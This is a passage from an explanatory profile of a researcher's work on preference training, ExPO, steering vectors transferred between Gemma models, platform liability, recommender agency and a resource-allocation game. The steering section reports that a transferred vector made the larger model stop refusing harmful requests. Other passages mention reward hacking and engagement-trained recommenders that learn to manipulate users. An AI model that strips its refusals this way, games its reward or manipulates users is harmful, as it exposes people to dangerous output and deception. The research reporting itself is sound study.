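If the squared gradient norm is 1 for the preferred answer and 4 for the rejected one, and the inner product of the two gradients is 1.5, the log-probability of the preferred answer changes by C(1 − 1.5) = −0.5C and that of the rejected answer by C(1.5 − 4) = −2.5C. The gap grows by 2C, which is the aim of DPO, but both answers become less likely. With C = 0.1, the preferred answer loses about 5% of its probability and the rejected one about 22%. If the norms are swapped, both answers become more likely, which is a safety problem when the rejected answer is dangerous.

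Answers that share a lot of wording tend to have a large inner product. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an old language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the right one became more likely. When both continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the right answer became less likely, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer. The theory doesn't fully account for this, since the inner product in these cases stayed below the threshold. The team suggested that their small-step approximation was too loose.

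They saw the same pattern with larger models on the Reddit summaries, where DPO lowered the probability of both answers. Methods that explicitly reward the preferred answer's own probability kept that probability rising.

Yuan and colleagues also proposed two remedies. One is to apply the loss only to the words that distinguish the answers. The other is to divide each gradient by its norm before subtracting. In the example above, the second remedy makes the changes C(1 − 0.75) = 0.25C for the preferred answer and C(1.5 − 2) = −0.5C for the rejected one, as intended. P-RLHF's loss uses the same kind of gap, so it should be open to the same problem.

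### Learning from problems the model can't solve

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so training doesn't need people's judgments. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same, so none is reinforced and only the penalty for drifting from the starting model affects training. With a success rate of one in a thousand and eight attempts per problem, every attempt fails more than 99% of the time.

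*ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by showing the model the correct answer, asking it to explain how to get there, and then training it to produce that explanation from the question alone. Liu worked on this with three others at UT Austin. An earlier method, STaR, used a similar trick, and the team wanted to explain why it works and extend it to reinforcement learning.

They argued that a good training example needs two properties. It must already be fairly likely under the model, because unlikely examples have little effect on the model's behavior. The example must also make the correct answer more likely than the model's own attempts do. Expert-written solutions often lack the first property, and the model's failed attempts lack the second.

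The team proved that explanations a model writes after seeing the answer are, on average, at least as likely to lead to that answer as explanations it writes without seeing it. Suppose half of a model's lines of reasoning reach the right answer 10% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, for an average of 20%. After seeing the answer, the model picks the better lines three times as often as the others, and the average rises to 25%. The proof assumes that the model adjusts to the answer exactly according to the rules of probability, which a real model may not do.

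The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on the MATH benchmark. The table gives the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training method | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 91% | 39% | 2% |
| GRPO with expert solutions | 95% | 65% | 12% |
| GRPO with ExPO | 96% | 76% | 23% |

The 2% and 23% figures come from training the same model in two different ways. Before either kind of training, the model solved only 9% of the hardest problems even with 128 attempts, so ExPO did more than make it repeat solutions it could already find by luck. The result is for a three-billion-parameter model from 2025 and is weak evidence about current frontier systems, for which these problems are no longer a serious test.

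Zhou and colleagues also combined ExPO with DPO, using either explanations or expert solutions as the preferred answers. Explanations gave better results in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was a Llama model on MATH, which scored 53.6% with expert solutions and 50.2% with explanations when the team refreshed the training examples as the model improved. With a fixed set of expert solutions, the loss fell almost to zero while the model learned little. The expert solutions were so unlikely at the start that a tiny increase in their probability was enough to reduce the loss, so the gap was again a poor measure of what the model had learned.

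ExPO needs a correct answer to start from, so it suits mathematics and code better than questions of taste. It also rewards explanations that may contain mistakes, since a model can reach a known answer by bad reasoning. Zhou and colleagues expected continued trial and error to correct some of these mistakes, and suggested relying less on the explanations as training goes on.

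## Public views on controllable AI and its influence on users

Liu's stated research goal is to "build controllable machine intelligence that serves humanity safely". Liu's homepage lists no interviews or signed statements on AI risk or regulation. The HUMAIN Lab's website has the broadest account of what Liu and the lab's other members want from AI.

The HUMAIN Lab describes its members as "passionate about AI and sometimes worried about it". They want AI to be useful, controllable and understandable, especially when it interacts with people on a large scale. They think control and understanding matter as much as capability. They don't say which dangers worry them or how likely they think those dangers are.

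Their long-term aim is a caring and capable personal assistant like Baymax, the healthcare robot in the film *Big Hero 6*. Such an assistant would remember a person's goals and changing circumstances, respect their privacy, and keep learning after its training ended. P-RLHF, whose embeddings are fixed, is only a small step toward that. An assistant that keeps learning is also harder to control, because nobody can test in advance what it will learn.

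The lab is also trying to separate a model's knowledge from its skills. This would help explain failures, since a model that gets a medical question wrong may lack a fact or reason badly from the facts it has. Members are working on tools to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

On an older page, the HUMAIN Lab also described plans to study the social and economic effects of large AI systems and to build tools for public policy, such as efficient ways to delete people's data. The newer page has no section on this.

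### Steering a large model with a small one

Liu and four colleagues at UT Austin worked on control more directly in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das et al., 2025). As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can push the model's output toward a behavior they want by adding a steering vector to its hidden states. To find this vector, they run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, one that shows the behavior and one that doesn't, and subtract the second set's average hidden state from the first's.

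The team wanted to know whether a steering vector from a small model would work in a larger one. They used two of Google's open models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-9B, whose hidden states have 2,304 and 3,584 numbers. They trained an affine map from one to the other, which multiplies by a matrix A and adds a constant p:

h_9B ≈ A h_2B + p

They expected this to work because models trained on similar data may learn the same underlying features and differ mainly in how they store them. On Bluesky, Liu wrote that small models could serve as "sandboxes to probe, understand, and even steer their much larger counterparts".

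A vector for mentioning dogs, found in the small model, made the larger model talk about dogs. Another vector from the small model made the larger one stop refusing harmful requests, about as effectively as a vector found in the larger model itself. GPT-4.1 judged 15 responses at each steering strength in the refusal test. People could therefore also use the technique to remove a safeguard.

The team then ran 13 multiple-choice tests on topics such as narcissism and whether the model believes humans are watching it. They measured how strongly Gemma-9B favored one answer over the other with its own steering vector and then with the transferred one. The average correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the same model answered the same questions both times, so with gentle steering even a vector that did nothing would give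 a high correlation. A comparison with random vectors would have shown how much this raised the correlations.

Bello and colleagues also compared lists of 16,384 features that other researchers had extracted from each model. They fitted a linear map between the lists, got a total error of about 114, and called this strong evidence that the features are linearly related. But if each feature vector has length 1, as is usual, fitting the same kind of map to pure noise would leave an error of about √(16,384 − 3,584), or 113, so the result may not be evidence at all. The random matrices they used for comparison gave much larger errors, but that could be because those matrices had larger entries.

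Their formula for transferring a steering vector also adds the constant p, which should cancel out because the vector is the difference between two averages. Suppose hidden states were single numbers and the map were 2h + 5. Averages of 3 and 1 in the small model would become 11 and 7 in the large one, so a steering vector of 2 should become 4, but adding the constant would make it 9. The same error would affect every transferred vector, though it matters little if p is small.

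The experiments cover one family of models. The team noted that concurrent work by Oozeer and others had found mixed or negative results for affine maps, and that nobody knew whether a very small model could steer a very large one. The savings are also uncertain, because training a map took 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while finding the refusal vector directly takes 256 prompts. The map saves effort only if researchers reuse it for many vectors.

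### When platforms become creators

Liu has written about regulation most directly in *When Curation Becomes Creation* (2021), an essay on social media written with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Lipton. It concerns Section 230, a provision of a 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what other people post. The provision was meant for companies that only carry messages. The three writers argued that social media companies do much more, because their algorithms select from a vast stock of short posts and photos. Since that stock contains almost any claim or opinion, a company can use it to assemble almost any picture of the world.

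They described a scale from curation to creation. The Drudge Report, a website of links to whole articles, is near the curation end, like a DJ's playlist. A blogger who combines words, quotes and photos from around the internet into a new post is a creator. Someone who takes single sentences out of context and arranges them into an account of a topic falls in between, but closer to the blogger. The three put Twitter's Explore screen in this middle range because it picked a few tweets, often from millions, to represent a story. They thought the main feed was less like creation, since it mostly showed recent posts from accounts the user followed.

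Liu and colleagues concluded that platforms should take on more responsibility as their influence grows, but didn't say at what level of influence liability should begin. Members of Congress Anna Eshoo and Tom Malinowski had proposed a cutoff in a bill that would treat any service using an algorithm to rank or recommend content as a content provider. The essay discusses the bill without endorsing it.

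Liu and colleagues admitted that it might seem absurd to give a company that selects posts the same legal status as the people who wrote them. They replied with the example of the Beastie Boys, who built their album *Paul's Boutique* largely from samples. People can regard the band as the album's creators without denying that the sampled musicians are creators too. In the same way, holding a platform responsible needn't excuse the original author.

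This shows that responsibility can be shared. But a band chooses each sample deliberately, whereas nobody at a platform has read most of the posts it ranks. A company liable for all those posts might remove anything risky, including lawful speech. The essay mentions the need to balance accountability with free speech but doesn't explain how.

### Modeling how AI and users change each other

Liu later worked with Dean, Dong and colleagues on a more technical way to study this influence. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), they argued that designers usually treat users as fixed, even though the systems change them. For example, a recommender trained to maximize engagement may learn to manipulate what people want.

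They called for formal interaction models. Such a model gives each user an internal state, a rule for how the AI's output changes that state, and a rule for how the state affects behavior. Satiation in Liu's rebounding bandits is one such state. In the paper's own example, the state is a viewer's attention span:

next attention = 0.5 × attention + video quality

watch time = attention × video quality

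If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality stays at 0.5, attention settles at 1 and watch time at 0.5. Halving quality therefore cuts watch time by three quarters in the long run, while a designer who assumed attention was fixed would expect watch time to fall by half.

Dean and colleagues proposed four uses for these models:

1. Specify how users react, in enough detail to build a simulator for training or testing a system.
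2. Monitor real systems. One of their examples is Liu's field test with comics readers, which found that the usual assumption of fixed tastes was wrong.
3. Anticipate effects on society, such as how a new ranking rule would change what creators make.
4. Control those effects, by choosing a better objective than engagement or by showing where public policy would work better than a new algorithm.

The best model depends on its use. A simulator must specify every reaction, while monitoring requires quantities that researchers can measure, such as clicks. A simple model is better for anticipating effects because it makes the causes easier to see.

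As a case study, Dean and colleagues reviewed research on recommender systems. Some researchers had modeled viewers, whose tastes move toward or away from what they see, and others had modeled creators, who compete for recommendations and may resort to clickbait. Few had combined the two, although Dean and colleagues expected problems such as polarization and addiction to depend on both.

They also found that most of the work was about anticipating or controlling effects, and little of it was about specifying or monitoring interactions. This imbalance is risky because an intervention can backfire if it relies on a model that nobody has checked against real users. Their position paper doesn't test whether formal interaction models improve a working system.

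### Measuring users' control over recommendations

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, including Liu, 2024) proposed two measures of user agency, a person's power over their own recommendations. Reachability is the highest chance of being shown a given item that a user can achieve by changing their own ratings. Stability is how little a user's recommendations change when someone else changes their ratings.

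Suppose a website shows someone almost nothing but cat videos. An auditor can ask whether the person would now have a more varied feed if they had rated those videos badly. If so, the narrow feed reflects their own choices, and the team wouldn't count it as a loss of agency. The auditor can also ask whether the site would still recommend only cat videos if the person started watching dog videos, which would mean the person has little control. To check stability, the auditor would change another user's ratings and see whether the first person's feed changed.

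The team tested the measures on two recommenders, matrix factorization and a recurrent neural network, using a public dataset of about a million movie ratings. Matrix factorization is a standard method that represents each user and each movie by a short list of numbers. It gave users more control over their own recommendations than the neural network did, but it also made those recommendations more sensitive to other people's ratings.

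Sharma and colleagues conclude that more randomness increases reachability, which contradicts their own experiments. Making recommendations less random made them more stable and let users raise an item's probability by a larger factor, sometimes about a thousand. These large factors can be misleading, because an item whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand will still rarely appear.

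Reachability also assumes that the user finds the best possible set of ratings, so a person could have high reachability without knowing how to get dog videos recommended.

### Dividing a shared resource

Working with Google DeepMind, Liu helped build people's reactions into the training of an AI system, much as Dean and colleagues recommended. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature Communications* and reports this work.

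Four players depend on a pool of 200 units. Each round, an allocator hands out units, and each player decides how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200. If everyone keeps too much, the pool runs out and the game ends.

The team recorded several hundred games and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then used reinforcement learning to train an allocator on these simulated players, rewarding it for the total amount the players kept. They tested it on new people, with 40 groups for each of four allocation rules. In the table, inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone ends up with the same amount.

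| Allocation rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional to each player's last return | 60% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained allocator | 65% | just over 0.2 |

Under equal shares, players could keep everything and rely on the others. Under the proportional rule, anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on, and no game ended with all four players still active. The trained allocator produced a surplus about 150% higher than the proportional rule, which was the best of the other three. It shared more equally when the pool was full. It also cut off players who returned too little, usually for one to five rounds, and then drew them back with a generous offer.

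The allocator's policy was hard to explain, so Koster and colleagues wrote a simpler rule that imitates it. The rule divides a share w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, where

w = (pool/200)^22

When the pool is full, the rule gives everyone the same amount. At 190 units, it divides only about 32% equally, and at 150, less than 0.2%. Players who have dropped out therefore get little until the pool has almost recovered and there is enough to give them a real chance to take part again.

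In a second experiment, the simple rule and the trained allocator produced similar surpluses, but the simple rule left players more equal. After retraining on more data, the allocator produced a somewhat higher surplus than the simple rule but again left players less equal. Players still rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play with it again.

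Some of that preference may come from the instructions. The researchers told players how the simple rule worked, but told those with the trained allocator only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Being easy to explain is an advantage, but the comparison doesn't show whether players liked the rule itself or the explanation.

The simulated players predicted the results for real people well, even under the simple rule, which wasn't in their training data. This is good evidence for simulating people before deploying a system, at least in a small game where researchers can record the same decision thousands of times. The participants were all from the UK and the US, and they couldn't talk to one another or make agreements, as people who share a fishery or a forest often can. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource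 games* (2026) extends the problem to networks, where each participant also serves as a local pool of resources for others.
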